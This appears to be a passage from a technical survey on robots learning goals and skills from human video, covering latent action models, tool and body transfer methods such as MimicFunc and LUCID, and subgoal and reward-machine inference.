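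The most direct remedy is to train the encoder to predict the true action for a few labelled pairs while it learns the codes. Lee and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on real robot footage. The first uses a code from one version of a scene to predict the next frame in another version, so only changes common to both help the prediction. The second uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, instead of raw pixels.

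| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | How much closer the prediction is to the swapped frame than to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction only | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| With action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |
| With codes exchanged between scenes | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| On DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |

An error of 1 in the middle column is no better than always guessing the average movement. All three remedies stopped the model from copying the swapped frame, but only the labels made it much better at recovering the movement, so keeping the surroundings out of the code does not guarantee that the code captures the action.

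The middle column also leaves out the arm's rotation and the gripper's opening and closing, because none of the models predicted these better than the average. A robot learning to open jars from these predictions would not have learned to twist the lid. Lee and colleagues trained from scratch on a small dataset, and a larger one might give better results. *DreamX* (2026), a latent action model based on a video-generating network, performed about equally well with and without action labels on a mixture of human and robot video, so the need for labels may depend on how much the network has already learned about motion.

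**Segmentation masks.** Fechner and colleagues leave the networks largely as they are and change which pixels count. An existing segmentation model, SAM 2.1, outlines the agent in every frame after someone has drawn a box around it in the first. With M equal to 1 on the agent's pixels in the next frame and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / (number of agent pixels)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A blowing curtain no longer contributes anything to the loss, so there is nothing to gain from recording it. The networks still see the full picture, including any object the agent is touching.

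This method, MaskLAM, was tested on two sets of simulated tasks with moving backgrounds. The Control Suite tasks use bodies such as a running cheetah, and also shake the camera and change the agent's colours. The Meta-World tasks use a robot arm. Return and success are scaled so that the expert that produced the data scores 1.

| Method | What it adds to LAPO | Control Suite, action error | Control Suite, return | Meta-World, action error | Meta-World, success |
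|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAOM-Labels | 128,000 action labels | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| LAOF | Prediction of the agent's apparent motion | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| LAPO-Slots | Division of the image into objects | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM | Masks from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

On the Control Suite, masks recovered the actions about as well as labels did, but the resulting policies earned much less reward. Fechner and colleagues suggest that codes trained with labels are more reliable when a policy reaches situations the data did not cover, which matters more in longer tasks. On Meta-World, MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000 labels for the final decoder, while LAPO needed nearly a hundred times as many.

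The masks can be fairly rough. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or enlarged the outlines by up to three pixels on Meta-World, the method still had lower action error than the label-free alternatives. However, if a mask covers only a hand, training does little to make the code record what happened to the object in it, because the loss is the same whether a lid turns or slips as long as the hand moves the same way.

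**Prompted vision-language features.** Nikulin and colleagues object that segmentation doesn't remove changes within an object's outline, such as a reflection sliding along a metal arm. Their model predicts features of the next frame instead of its pixels. The features come from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which receives each frame with a written prompt. The best prompt was an instruction to ignore the background and attend to the robot arm and the task object.

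Molmo, the best of the vision-language models, raised success on ten Meta-World tasks about sixfold, though from close to zero. Newer models were not reliably better. InstructBLIP produced more useful features than Gemma-3, which is considerably newer. Nikulin and colleagues chose the prompts and settings by checking the codes against true actions, which they acknowledge may be impractical outside a simulator.

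They also found that DINOv2 features were among the worst targets they tried, although the same network helped in Lee and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the background videos contained people and other moving things. DINOv2 may pick out moving objects, but without a prompt it can't distinguish the ones the agent controls from the rest.

**Codes built from separate effects**

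In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that video alone cannot in general identify the true action. For example, a cup may move left in the frame because someone pushed it or because the camera turned. They compare the problem to finding u from u² = 1, where both 1 and −1 fit.

The method is therefore meant to describe every change in a form that makes the agent's part easy to pick out later. It compares the outlines in two frames, divides the result into patches, and matches each patch to one of 16 to 128 reusable patterns, such as a small shift to the right. A second network, which also takes the current frame as input, combines the patterns into one code.

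With 32 labelled trajectories on the cheetah task, the best version of the new method had an average return of 43.8, with a large standard deviation of 27. A LAPO model with a code of the same size averaged 13.6, and a rival method that divides the scene into four factors scored 40.5. Much of the gain over LAPO came from predicting DINOv2 features, since the version that predicted pixels scored only 20.5. On a walking task, the new method had no real advantage with 32 labelled trajectories. With 128, it scored between 33.9 and 39.0, depending on the number of patterns, and LAPO scored 25.1.

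The experiment also showed that codes can be easy to predict without being useful. Policies were slightly better at predicting LAPO's codes from the current frame, but the decoder was much worse at turning them into real actions.

Most of the effective remedies add information that is not in the video. A person supplies the true actions, draws a box around the agent, or writes a prompt that names the arm and the object. Such a prompt already gives the learner part of the purpose by identifying the object the task is about.

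### From a recovered action to a purpose

Once a learner has filled in the missing actions, it can apply the IRL methods described earlier, but it will treat a wrong label as a choice the demonstrator made. In the worked jar example, the informed learner saw the person heat the lid and twist it, and assigned a probability of 0.69 to "open the jar". Suppose her hand hides the lid and the inverse model labels the twist as stopping. Someone who wants the jar open would almost never heat the lid and then stop, so the probability the learner assigns to that goal falls below 0.001.

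The learner can guard against inferring the wrong action by keeping both possibilities. If the images are nine times as likely under stopping as under twisting, it can average the two likelihoods with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its belief in "open the jar" is then 0.18, which is still too low, but later evidence can correct it much more easily than if the learner had settled on stopping.

Correct action labels do not specify a goal either. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* describes the policy that VPT learns from general Minecraft videos as "generic and undirected". It imitates players who were all doing different things. To make it gather materials and build a basic house, OpenAI had to fine-tune it on demonstrations of those tasks. The policy's input also covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so it has no direct record of anything a player did earlier to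 prepare for a later step.

Human video also leaves out other information relevant to the purpose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, point out that it contains no robot commands, and that images cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot would need. The squeeze on the child-safe cap is one such force. The robot also has to translate the movement to its own body.

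A latent action model learns from changes between nearby frames, so it can miss effects that aren't visible. After a few seconds of rinsing under the tap, the lid looks wet, but a warm lid looks the same as a cold one. The latent code will record the water and the position of the hand, and a few labelled examples can match it to the right command. However, the uninformed learner in the worked example had this information from the start and still favoured the wrong goal.

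## Transferring skills across unfamiliar tools and different bodies

A learner that recovers all the demonstrated actions may still be unable to use them, because the same movement has a different effect with a different hand or tool. Suppose a person hits a nail with a hammer whose head is 20 cm from her grip. If a robot copies her wrist movement with a hammer whose head is 30 cm from its grip, the head comes down 10 cm beyond the nail. To hit the nail, the robot has to hold its hand 10 cm further back than she did.

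This is the correspondence problem from the opening section, but here the tool causes it, not the body. *BridgeACT* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the direct transfer of human motion to a robot "fundamentally ill-posed" because different hands may do the same task with different joint movements, contacts and controls.

### What to match instead

A learner that cannot match the movement has to match something else. Write φ(s) for the features of a state that it tries to reproduce. When the demonstrator takes action a, the learner looks for an action b of its own such that

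E[ φ(s′) | s, b, learner's body and tool ] ≈ E[ φ(s′) | s, a, demonstrator's body and tool ]

The features might be the object's path, the points where the hand touches the object, the position of the tool's working part, or progress towards the outcome.

Choosing the features involves guessing the demonstration's purpose. If φ records the wetness of the jar's lid but not its temperature, a robot that runs the lid under cold water can match the demonstrated features exactly and still fail to loosen the lid.

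In their survey of first-person human video, Wang and colleagues distinguish four ways to use it: converting it into robot-format data, extracting explicit signals such as object motion, pretraining visual networks, and learning latent actions (the codes described in the previous section). Most of the systems below rely on explicit signals, so a person can inspect what the robot is meant to match.

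### Matching the working part of a tool

*MimicFunc* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) transfers a skill from one tool to another by matching their function. The robot gets one depth-camera video of a person using a tool, such as pouring from a mug into a bowl, and a sentence that names the tool, the target and the function. It then has to do the same job with a different tool.

The system finds three moments in the video: the start, the grasp, and the moment when the tool acts on the target. It uses them to locate three points on the tool:

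- The *grasp point*, g, is the middle of the area where the fingertips meet the tool.
- The *centre point*, c, is the centre of a box drawn around the tool.
- The *function point*, f, is where the tool acts on the target, such as the lip of the mug. The mug never touches the bowl, so contact cannot reveal this point. A vision-language model picks it from candidates marked on the image.

The system tracks these points through the video and records their positions relative to the target, so the bowl can stand anywhere on the table. The points define a set of axes called the *function frame*, with its origin at f:

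v = (f − c) / ‖f − c‖

u = (g − f) / ‖g − f‖

n = (u × v) / ‖u × v‖

The function axis v points from the centre of the tool to its working part, and n is perpendicular to the plane through all three points. Take a mug with its centre at (0, 0, 0), its lip at (4, 0, 5) and the grasp on its handle at (−6, 0, 0), in centimetres with the third number as height. Then v is about (0.62, 0, 0.78) and n is (0, 1, 0), the direction of the horizontal line the mug tips around to pour. A tall jug with its lip at (7, 0, 11) and its grasp at (−12, 0, 2) gives the same n, so the robot can tip both around the same line despite their different shapes. The definition works less well for a tool like a screwdriver, whose three points lie almost in a straight line, because u × v is then close to zero and a small error in one point can rotate the plane by a large angle.

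**Finding the points on a new tool.** Given the demonstrated tool with its points marked, a vision-language model proposes a region on the new one. A second network, which matches corresponding parts of images, then picks the exact spot. On 150 test images, this method placed the function point an average of 18.5 pixels from where volunteers had put it. The average error was 33.5 pixels with the matching network alone, and 56.1 pixels with a vision-language model that had no demonstration to refer to.

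To align the two tools' frames, the system places the new tool's function point where the old tool's was at the moment of use. It points the new tool's function axis in the same direction as the old one's, then rotates the tool until the two planes line up. A vision-language model checks a rendered image of the result. If the tool would not work in that position, the system adjusts the point or axis responsible and tries again.

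**Planning the path.** With fₜ and Rₜ for the position and orientation of the demonstrated frame at time t, and f′ₜ and R′ₜ for those of the new one, the system solves

minimise Σₜ ( ‖f′ₜ − fₜ‖² + ‖Log(R′ₜ Rₜᵀ)‖² )

The second term is the squared angle between the two orientations. The path must start where the new tool lies and pass through the aligned position at the moment of use. The sum omits the first 30 per cent of the path because the two tools may start in very different places. The system computes where the gripper has to go only after it has found this path. With the longer hammer, the gripper ends up 10 cm further back, although the system has no rule about hammer lengths.

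Tang and colleagues tested MimicFunc and three earlier methods on pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding, using five tools for each function and 10 trials for each of the 25 tasks. For each function, one tool had appeared in the demonstration video and four were new, including two from a different category of object. With the new tools, MimicFunc succeeded in 79.5 per cent of trials. DINOBot, which matches parts by their appearance, was the best of the earlier methods at 57.5 per cent. All four methods exceeded 70 per cent with the demonstrated tool, so MimicFunc's advantage is mainly with unfamiliar tools. In tasks that chained two or three functions, MimicFunc completed 19 of 25 attempts (76 per cent).

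Some success criteria were lenient. For example, a cut counted if the blade touched the target from above, even if it did not go through. Most failures came from grasping and from the planned path. Tools slipped or flipped in the gripper, or bumped into the target in tasks such as scrubbing a plate. More accurate function points would not prevent these failures, and Tang and colleagues consider touch sensing essential for the contact-heavy tasks.

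MimicFunc also used the robot's own successful runs to train a behavioural clone. Recording a human video takes about 5 seconds, whereas steering the robot through a demonstration takes 48. When trained on 50 pouring demonstrations from each source, the clone succeeded 53.85 per cent of the time with MimicFunc's data and 46.15 per cent with human-steered data. Those percentages would fit seven and six successes in 13 trials each, a difference too small to show that the generated data are better.

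### Following the object

A simpler choice is to match the path of the whole tool, on the assumption that a spoon has to move in much the same way whoever holds it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixel to Poses*, built a system on this idea called P2P-T. It describes the tool at each moment by its *pose*, meaning its position and orientation, in a single matrix:

P = [ R  T ; 0  1 ]

R is a 3-by-3 rotation, T holds the three coordinates of the tool's centre, and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.

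Software outlined the tool in each video, built a 3D model of it and fitted the model to every frame. People then checked the results and discarded 27 per cent of the clips. They discarded 38 per cent of the screwdriver clips, because a nearly symmetrical tool looks almost the same as it turns. The remaining 3,094 clips covered 17 kinds of tool. One network learned to predict the tool's next poses from a picture, a written instruction and the tool's current pose, and a second network turned those predictions into arm movements.

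The second network still needed fine-tuning on 100 robot demonstrations. Over six tool tasks with 50 trials each, P2P-T succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the best general-purpose robot policy, π0.5, after fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations. P2P-T did about as well with the screwdriver (54 per cent) as with the other tools, despite the tracking problems. A similar action network that received only the tool's current pose, without the predictions, succeeded 32 per cent of the time with the hammer and 36 per cent with the cup, compared with P2P-T's 59 and 60. The robot therefore seems to benefit from receiving predictions of where the tool should go next, in addition to its current pose. All the trials used one arm with one gripper, so they do not show how well the predictions transfer to other robots.

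An object's path says nothing about how to take hold of it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, object that methods which track only the object lose how the hand approaches, grasps and releases it. Their system therefore also records the hand's pose relative to each object. If T_O and T_H are the poses of object and hand as matrices, the relative pose is T_O⁻¹ T_H. Moving the camera multiplies both by the same matrix C, which cancels:

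(C T_O)⁻¹ (C T_H) = T_O⁻¹ C⁻¹ C T_H = T_O⁻¹ T_H

The demonstrator films with a camera in her glasses, which moves whenever she turns her head. The system treats her thumb and forefinger as the jaws of a gripper and replaces her arm in the images with a drawn gripper.

HumanEgo succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials after training on 30 minutes of human video for each task and no robot demonstrations. The four tasks, tested 40 times each, were serving bread, unstacking cups, watering flowers with two arms and turning a crank. Five other methods that learned from the same videos scored between 1.9 and 45 per cent on average, though Wang and colleagues reimplemented all five. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on 30 minutes of data from a human-steered robot scored 51.2 per cent.

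When the hand hides an object, HumanEgo treats the two as rigidly joined from the moment of the grasp. This would matter for some tools. For example, the system would not detect a hidden screwdriver rolling between the fingers.

### Which object acts on which

BridgeACT matches the movement of a *tool* relative to a *target*. When a person cuts fruit, the knife is the tool and the fruit is the target. When she opens an oven, her hand is the tool, and the robot's gripper later takes its place. Like HumanEgo's relative poses, this makes the result less sensitive to movements of a head-mounted camera.

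Han and colleagues trained the system on more than 60,000 clips of 1.5 seconds each, without any robot demonstrations. At run time, it receives a camera view and a written instruction. A vision-language model works out which objects and parts the instruction involves, segmentation software outlines them, and a second check asks whether they would actually serve the purpose. The system then samples 128 points from the tool and target regions and predicts how each will move. To turn the predictions into a robot movement, it finds the single rotation R and shift T that best carry the points xᵢ to their predicted positions yᵢ:

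minimise Σᵢ ‖R xᵢ + T − yᵢ‖²

The robot repeats this with new observations as it moves. The table gives successes out of 10. General Flow is an earlier method that also predicts how points move but does not plan grasps, so Han and colleagues placed the object in the gripper before each of its trials, which gave it an advantage.

| Task | General Flow | BridgeACT | BridgeACT, new objects | BridgeACT, new scenes |
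|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Place | 6 | 8 | – | – |
| Open | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Close | 6 | 9 | – | – |
| Pour | 0 | 4 | – | – |
| Cut | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When an oven door opens or closes, points farther from the hinge move farther. If the door turns 30 degrees, a point 10 cm from the hinge moves about 5 cm and a point 40 cm away moves about 21 cm. BridgeACT predicted this pattern, while General Flow predicted the reverse. Even so, Han and colleagues say that rotation remains hard to infer from human video and that fine manipulation needs more precise control of contact. Pouring and cutting, the two tasks with the weakest results, depend heavily on these abilities, as does twisting a lid.

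### One network for intent, another for control

*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) uses an *intent model* to learn from human video what should happen in the scene, and a separate controller to learn in simulation how a particular robot can make it happen.

The intent model takes recent frames from a depth camera, a set of points on the object and the current pose of the palm. It predicts where the points and the palm will be over the next second. For stirring, wiping and putting objects into a bin, it learned from 20,000 clips per task, mostly from YouTube. The human hands and arms in the training frames were heavily altered because the model would later see a robot's hand in their place.

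The controller trains in simulation, without human video, by moving objects assembled from simple shapes along random paths. Its reward depends mainly on how closely the object follows its path. The reward for following the palm is smaller, so the robot can move differently where its body requires it. Each robot body has its own controller, but all of them can use the same intent model. At run time, the intent model makes a new prediction about once a second, and the controller acts 50 times a second.

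LUCID succeeded 73 per cent of the time on average, over 30 trials of each task with unfamiliar objects, tables and camera positions. Gupta and colleagues also tested the same controller with a fixed plan, a video of the whole task that Veo 3.1 generated from the first image, and it succeeded 28 per cent of the time. If the robot fumbles a spoon and it lands somewhere else, the robot cannot recover because the plan isn't updated. However, the video generator also added false details, such as a clean patch where nobody had wiped, so the lack of updates may not explain the whole gap.

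The most direct test of transfer between bodies used two other tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and threading a cable through two fixtures. The intent model was trained on an hour of smartphone video per task. A robot hand and a two-jaw gripper each succeeded in 19 of 30 trials overall, but the gripper was better with the thin cable.

LUCID failed when the robot's hand hid the spoon from the camera, when a ball rolled off the table, and when the robot lifted the cloth while the mark was still visible. In the binning task, with 1,000 or 2,000 video clips the robot reached the object but did not identify the bin, and with 5,000 to 10,000 it found the bin but often missed on release. More video would not solve every problem, because the predictions leave out finger positions and fine contact.

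### Learning a reward from progress

LUCID rewards its controller for following a path, not for completing the task. An earlier method, *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), learned a reward for progress from videos of different bodies doing the same task.

XIRL trains a network to turn each video frame o into a list of numbers, φ(o). Training takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the most similar code in another, and then looks for the closest match back in the first video. If the search does not return to where it started, training adjusts the network. The bodies look different, so the codes that survive this round trip tend to record how far the task has progressed. The reward is

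r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ_goal‖² / κ

where φ_goal is the average code of the final frames and κ sets the scale. A robot with a new body then learns by trial and error to increase this reward.

The main test was a simulated sweeping task with a gripper and sticks of different lengths. A long stick can push all the debris into the target area at once, while a short one has to move the pieces separately. The reward allows both strategies because it depends on the current frame, not on the action. This also avoids one cause of the failures under new dynamics described earlier.

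XIRL can only reward visible progress, so a robot would receive little reward for heating a lid. It also needs videos that all show the same task. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) extended the idea by comparing objects and their relations instead of whole images, which makes the reward less sensitive to backgrounds and textures.

Newer systems such as MimicFunc and LUCID replace the progress score with an explicit path for the tool or object. This lets LUCID use one reward for every task, and the robot doesn't have to discover each task by trial and error. But following a path also makes the robot copy the demonstrator's method more closely. If the videos show people sweeping up pieces one at a time, a path-following robot with a long stick will tend to do the same, whereas XIRL's reward allows it to sweep them all together.

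### Choosing a substitute tool

In all the systems so far, someone has already chosen the tool. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that can pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick and must now choose among objects such as crowbars, canes and a selfie stick. The paper's method, ToolAnalogy, tests what would have happened if the hockey stick had been different.

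A vision-language model first suggests features of the stick that might matter. An editing program then changes one feature at a time in a 3D model of the stick, and the robot tries each version in a simulator. If changing a feature changes how often the robot succeeds, the method treats that feature as a cause of success. For pulling, the shaft's length and diameter, the blade's length and angle, and the stick's mass all mattered. The blade's width and thickness made almost no difference. The method then simulates combinations of the important features to find the range in which the tool works.

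To judge a real object, the system reshapes its model of the hockey stick to match the object as closely as possible. It measures the match by the *Chamfer distance*, which is based on how far each point on one shape is from the nearest point on the other. It then checks whether the important features fall within the working range. The robot also uses the reshaped model to determine where to grip the object and which part should touch the puck.

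Akbulut and colleagues tried the real objects to find out which were suitable. If n objects were suitable, a method's score was the fraction of them that appeared in its top n guesses. The figures below therefore measure choice of tool, not success at the task.

| Task | ToolAnalogy | GPT-5.2, asked directly | With full 3D models of every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a puck | 90% | 20% | 100% |
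| Scooping sweets from a bowl | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Choosing a platform to reach a shelf | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

In simulation, ToolAnalogy did much better than a language model, which tended to recommend tools that looked right but were too heavy for the robot. On the shelf task, however, an image-based tool detector also scored 66.7 per cent. Scooping remained difficult even with full 3D models, so better shape recognition alone would probably not solve it.

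Two of the 24 objects, a toy shoe that bent and a metal spoon with unevenly distributed mass, behaved differently in reality than in simulation. The method does not handle friction, and it cannot identify a cause missing from the vision-language model's output.

A robot could in principle use the same kind of test to work out why a person holds a jar lid under hot water. It could vary the water's temperature, flow and soapiness in a simulator that includes thermal expansion. Only the temperature would affect whether the jar opened, so a kettle would be a good substitute and a sponge would not. In a simulator without thermal expansion, none of the changes would have an effect, and the robot would know no more than the learner that mistook the rinse for washing.

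### Who supplies the purpose

These systems differ in how much of the purpose they receive in words.

| System | What people tell it in words | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MimicFunc | The tool, the target and the function | One video, which shows how to move the tool |
| BridgeACT | An instruction | Models that pick out the relevant objects, parts and movements |
| P2P-T | An instruction | Learned predictions of the tool's path |
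| ToolAnalogy | The task and how the robot will move | Simulated tests of which features matter |
| HumanEgo | The names of the objects | Videos that all show one task |
| LUCID | No task instruction | Clips that researchers filtered for one task |
| XIRL | No task instruction | Videos that all show one task |

For the last three systems, people convey much of the function through their choice of videos instead of stating it in words. None of the seven systems has to infer from a single unlabelled recording whether a person is washing a lid or loosening it.

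LUCID comes closest to inferring a purpose when it goes beyond its assigned task. After the robot had wiped up some ketchup with a tissue, Gupta and colleagues placed a bin nearby, and the robot threw the tissue away. They had not trained the wiping model specifically to do this, and suggest that some of the 20,000 wiping clips happened to show people throwing tissues away. The model had learned what usually follows wiping, which is useful when that is what the person wants. This is less useful when a task has no visible end, such as stirring, which LUCID's robot continues until someone stops it.

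## Finding the stages of a long task

In Steinhardt and Evans's example from the opening section, a person does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys dull work is wrong on only one day, so it can predict her actions better than a slightly flawed model that includes the right goal.

Scoring the models by the probability they give to each choice does not remove the problem. Suppose the dull-work model gives "work" a probability of 0.99 every day, including day 100, when she stops to collect the payoff. It then gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. Suppose the right-goal model is slightly off and gives each day's actual choice a probability of 0.94, so that the whole record gets 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021. The right-goal model then scores lower, even though it rates the actual choice as the most likely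 one on all 100 days.

The objection to the example was that a model with the right goal should predict the details of the work better. In the calculation above, an advantage of 1 per cent a day would reverse the result, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7. But the advantage may not appear every day. In the language models that Steinhardt and Evans use as a comparison, tree structure helped only with uncommon sentences. Similarly, a plan may affect a person's visible actions on only a few days.

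The two models make very different predictions once something changes. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the dull-work model predicts that she will ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right.

The learner also needs a long record of one person, but short snapshots of many people are much more common. If half of a group is studying one afternoon and the other half is relaxing, the two halves may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

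### Cutting a demonstration into subgoals

A learner can simplify a long task by cutting the trajectory into pieces and inferring a nearby goal for each one. In Michini and How's Bayesian nonparametric IRL, each piece has a reward of 1 at a single subgoal state and 0 everywhere else. The Boltzmann rule then measures how well the recorded actions fit that subgoal.

Nobody has to fix the number of pieces in advance. Before considering the fit, the method assigns each of the n recorded steps to a piece with these probabilities:

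P(existing piece j) = mⱼ / (n − 1 + η)

P(new piece) = η / (n − 1 + η)

Here mⱼ is the number of other steps already in piece j, and η controls how readily the method starts a new piece. With ten steps, η = 1 and the other nine steps split into pieces of six and three, the remaining step joins the larger piece with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new piece with probability 0.1. The method reassigns steps and subgoals many times and keeps the most probable arrangement.

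For the jar, this could give the subgoals "warm lid" and then "open jar". A robot with these subgoals would go on to open the jar after the rinse, while the learner that mistook the rinse for washing might stop there. But the subgoals don't include the reason for warming the lid, so the robot would keep heating lids even after someone gave it a rubber grip.

A list of subgoals also leaves out how to move between them. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints that apply only within one piece. Their method, CBN-IRL, checks whether a feature f, such as the angle between a clamp and a pipe, stays close to its average value f̂ during that piece:

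|f − f̂| ≤ ζ

The tolerance ζ sets how strict the constraint is. When the robot plans, it rules out every state that breaks an active constraint. The arm can therefore move freely until it reaches the pipe, and must then keep the clamp aligned.

Park and colleagues gave each method one demonstration of passing a clamp along a straight pipe. They then tested each method in simulation from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. The ranges cover two values of η.

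| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals and constraints (CBN-IRL) | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The subgoal-only method failed on every bend, whether it inferred 3 subgoals or 17, because adding points along a straight pipe doesn't show how to follow a curved one. A real UR5 robot arm moved a clamp around several bends and inserted a screwdriver into an unfamiliar pegboard, using what it had learned from simpler simulated versions of the tasks.

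These are strong results from a single demonstration, but the researchers chose the short list of features, which included the clamp's distance from the pipe's centre line and its angle to the pipe. The learner worked out when alignment mattered by choosing from that list.

### Cutting where the reward changes

CBN-IRL needs the demonstrator's actions, but *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) finds the stages of a task from video alone. It describes each frame as a graph of the objects and the distances between them. It leaves out the robot and gives double weight to objects that have moved. As in XIRL, the reward measures how close the current frame is to the final frames of the demonstrations.

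In a long task, this reward tends to rise in steps. For instance, it changes little while the arm reaches for a shoe and jumps when the shoe lands in the box. GORDON cuts the videos into stages where the slope of the reward changes sharply. It then learns a separate reward and policy for each stage and runs the policies in order.

Protopapa and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks with 25 videos each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the whole task, averaged over five training runs.

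| Task | One hand-designed reward | A hand-designed reward for each stage | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 0 | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| Put shoes in a box | 0 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| Take shoes out of a box | 0 | 41.2 | 56.2 |
| Empty a container | 0 | 23.8 | 64.8 |
| Average | 0 | 49.0 | 74.4 |

XIRL and its graph-based successor, which also used one reward for the whole task, scored 0 on all four. Much of GORDON's advantage probably comes from dividing the task into stages at all, since that alone raised the score of the hand-designed rewards from 0 to 49 per cent.

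Another part comes from a bonus that the robot receives when a trained classifier classifies a stage as complete. Without any bonus, the policies for the shoe task opened the box 86 per cent of the time but placed the first shoe only 2.5 per cent of the time. The simulator also supplied the name and exact position of every object. GORDON's reward, like XIRL's, would not register the heating of a lid.

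### Reward machines

A chain of subgoals is awkward when the correct action in a place depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a person in a hall has to fetch coffee from a machine to the left and take it to an office to the right. She goes left to the machine, comes back to the hall, and then goes right.

If a learner records only her location, its record shows her leaving the hall once to the left and once to the right. Under the Boltzmann rule, this means she is indifferent between the two directions. A behavioural clone trained on the same record would turn left or right at random whenever it reached the hall.

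A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It is a small automaton whose nodes stand for stages of the task. A *labelling function* turns each state into an event, such as "at the coffee machine", and the event and the current node together determine the next node and the reward. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a similar coffee errand as their example. For the hall, the machine looks like this:

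| Current node | In the hall | At the coffee machine | At the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "has coffee", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Has coffee | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "delivered", reward 1 |
| Delivered | End | End | End |

The reward depends on her history, but it becomes an ordinary reward again if the learner treats each pair of location and node as a state. With a discount factor of 0.9, and the best choices afterwards, the two directions have these values in the hall:

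| Current node | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |
| Has coffee | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1 |

If she has no coffee, going right wastes two moves, because she has to come back. Once she has it, going left wastes two.

The learner could instead remember everywhere she has been, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Ten steps among three places produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories, while three places and three nodes make only nine pairs.

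Errors in the labels can lead to an incorrect reward machine. If a sensor sometimes misses the coffee machine, a learner may conclude that the errand doesn't require a visit there. Parac and colleagues address this by giving each event a probability. With noisy labels, their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines. However, their agents learned from their own attempts and could observe when they had reached the goal. A learner that only watches someone else may not know when the goal has been reached.

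### Inferring the machine from choices

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the nodes and the labels from behaviour. Their algorithm takes as input the dynamics, an upper limit on the number of nodes, and how the demonstrator acts in each state after each history up to a certain length. It receives no rewards, labels or nodes.

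The method relies on the fact that two histories must end in different nodes if they lead to different choices in the same state, because the state and the node together determine the demonstrator's policy. In the errand, she goes left after the history "hall" and right after "hall, coffee machine, hall", so the machine needs at least two nodes.

The learner represents the problem with yes-or-no variables, such as "the event p moves the machine from node i to node j" and "location k produces the event p". Each node must have exactly one destination for each event, and each location must produce exactly one event. If two histories lead to different choices, they must end in different nodes. A satisfiability solver then finds values that meet all these requirements at once, and those values define the machine.

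We can also require that repeating an event does not move the machine on again. The solver then has to give the coffee machine a different label from the hall, because otherwise the two histories would end in the same node. The learner can therefore identify the coffee machine as relevant to the errand without any information about coffee.

**How much history is enough.** Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

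|S| × u_max²

are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states and u_max the maximum number of nodes. For 10 states and 3 nodes, this is 10 × 3² = 90.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. The combination of state, true node and candidate node can take at most |S| × u_max × u_max values, so a history longer than that must repeat a combination. If the loop between the repeats is cut out, both machines still end in the same nodes. Any error in the candidate that a long history exposes can therefore be exposed by a shorter one.

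Checking every history of that length would usually be impossible. Even if each state led to only two others, there would be about 10²⁷ histories of length 90. In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. Shehab and colleagues tested a robot patrolling four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid. The formula gives a length of 256 for four nodes, but histories of length 9 identified the machine.

Even with histories of length 9, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs with different choices. To choose its questions, the active version of the method starts from shorter histories and collects candidate machines that fit them. It then samples some of these candidates and looks for a pair of longer histories that half of the sample place in the same node and half place in different nodes. The learner asks the demonstrator how she would act after each history. If her choices differ, every candidate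 that put the two histories in the same node is wrong.

If her choices are the same, the learner can't tell whether the stages are the same or different, because two different stages may call for the same action. The method would therefore work poorly on the 99-day example, where the person makes the same choice day after day and the learner has no reason to separate the early stages from the late ones.

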